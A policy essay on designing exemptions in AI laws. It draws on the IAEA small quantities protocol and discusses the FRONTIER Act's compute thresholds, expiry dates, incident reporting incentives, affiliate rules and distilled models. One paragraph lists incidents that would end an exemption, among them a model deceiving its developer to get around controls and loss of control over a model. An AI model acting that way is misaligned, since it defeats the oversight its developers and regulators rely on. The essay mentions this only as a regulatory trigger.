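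But the protocol also suspended the rules that would have shown whether a state still qualified. The state didn't have to give the IAEA an initial inventory, and inspectors couldn't routinely check its claim to hold so little. It also didn't have to tell the agency about a new nuclear facility until six months before bringing in nuclear material, so it could finish most of a reactor while still exempt. This was a weakness even if no state had exploited it, because the IAEA had no good way to find out whether one had.

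In September 2005, the agency's board tightened the terms. Under the revised protocol, a state must declare its nuclear material, report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, and accept inspections if the agency asks for them. A state that has or plans a facility no longer qualifies. States with very little material remained exempt from most of the routine procedures.

The board couldn't impose the new terms on states that already had the old ones, because each protocol was an agreement that couldn't be changed without the state's consent. Some states kept the old terms for many years. The board had approved Saudi Arabia's protocol in June 2005, three months before the reform, and the country gave it up only at the end of 2024, while it was building its first research reactor.

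An AI law could avoid all three problems. An exempt developer would still report the facts its exemption depends on, such as its compute and the results of a short screening test. It would notify the regulator when it decided on a larger training run, not when it finished. The law would state from the start that the terms can change, so that no developer could claim a right to the old ones. But AI regulators have a harder job than the IAEA in one respect, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The IAEA's limits have stayed meaningful for decades because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little.

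### Ending an exemption on time

An exemption with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, so it can't continue just because a regulator does nothing. The FRONTIER Act uses expiry dates only for restrictions, and its exemption below 10^26 FLOP has no end date. A provisional order to suspend a model lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the government can renew a final order only on a fresh finding of risk.

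How long an exemption should last depends on how fast the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. If a regulator with the power to lower a threshold followed FRONTIER's timetable, a change could take effect two and a half years after the previous review, even if writing the rule took no time. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about 16-fold at a rate of threefold a year, or about 316-fold at tenfold a year. During a one-year exemption, it would fall only three- or tenfold. A developer whose model hasn't changed could renew quickly, with just a short form and a repeat of the screening test.

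Some events should end an exemption before it expires. The clearest is a finding by the developer, the regulator or an outside researcher that the model has a dangerous ability. A serious incident should also end it. The FRONTIER Act counts theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as critical incidents, even if nobody has been hurt. Any of these at an exempt developer would show that its risk was higher than the regulator assumed.

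If reporting an incident costs a developer its exemption, however, the developer has a reason to hide the incident. Suppose losing the exemption costs $1.5 million in the first year, and the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering a hidden incident. A developer that is caught pays the same $1.5 million plus a fine. Hiding the incident is then cheaper on average unless the fine is above $3.5 million, which could bankrupt a small firm. If the government paid half of the first year's costs for developers that reported promptly, a fine above $1 million would be enough to make reporting cheaper. Developers that report promptly should get help with their new duties, but not a longer exemption.

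A company can also keep an exemption it has outgrown by changing its structure. California and FRONTIER both count affiliates' revenue together, and FRONTIER does the same for spending. Under FRONTIER's text, a developer's tier depends on its totals over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month, so moving a few invoices into January would achieve little. The text also makes clear, as the sponsors' summary did not, that the 36-month period applies to revenue as well as spending, and that a developer must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up a tier. The laboratory with $2 billion in yearly spending and no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier.

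Counting affiliates can include too few companies or too many. FRONTIER defines affiliates by control, so a large company that owns a big minority stake in a startup and supplies its chips may not count as one. An investment fund that controlled several unrelated startups, however, could make them all affiliates of one another. A regulator needs some discretion to handle both cases. It should also treat a new company that takes over an exempt developer's models and staff as the same developer, with the same expiry date for its exemption.

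California and FRONTIER both include later training in a model's total compute, so it can be unclear whose compute counts when one firm modifies another's model. Under FRONTIER, as in California, a small firm probably doesn't become a frontier developer by lightly modifying someone else's very large model, because the definition refers to training a model with more than the threshold amount of compute. FRONTIER's wording is less explicit than California's, though, so a court might have to decide. SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold for firms that modify models, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Thresholds of this kind miss cheap modifications that remove a model's safeguards.

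Distillation is even harder to count. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its parent model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP, the distilled model would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below every main threshold. The ratio may not hold for the hardest skills, as Kimi K3's weak results on advanced exploits suggest. But a rule that counts only the developer's own compute, as the European Commission's does, could miss a very capable model.

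Adding the parent model's compute would overcorrect. A small translation model trained on a frontier model's outputs would count as a frontier model, however harmless it was. Its developer might also be unable to calculate the total, since the leading companies rarely publish their compute. When Epoch AI used test scores to estimate the compute of models whose figures were known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A better rule would require testing for any model distilled from one above the threshold. The developer would declare the parent model and run the screening test, and would keep its exemption if the dangerous abilities hadn't transferred.
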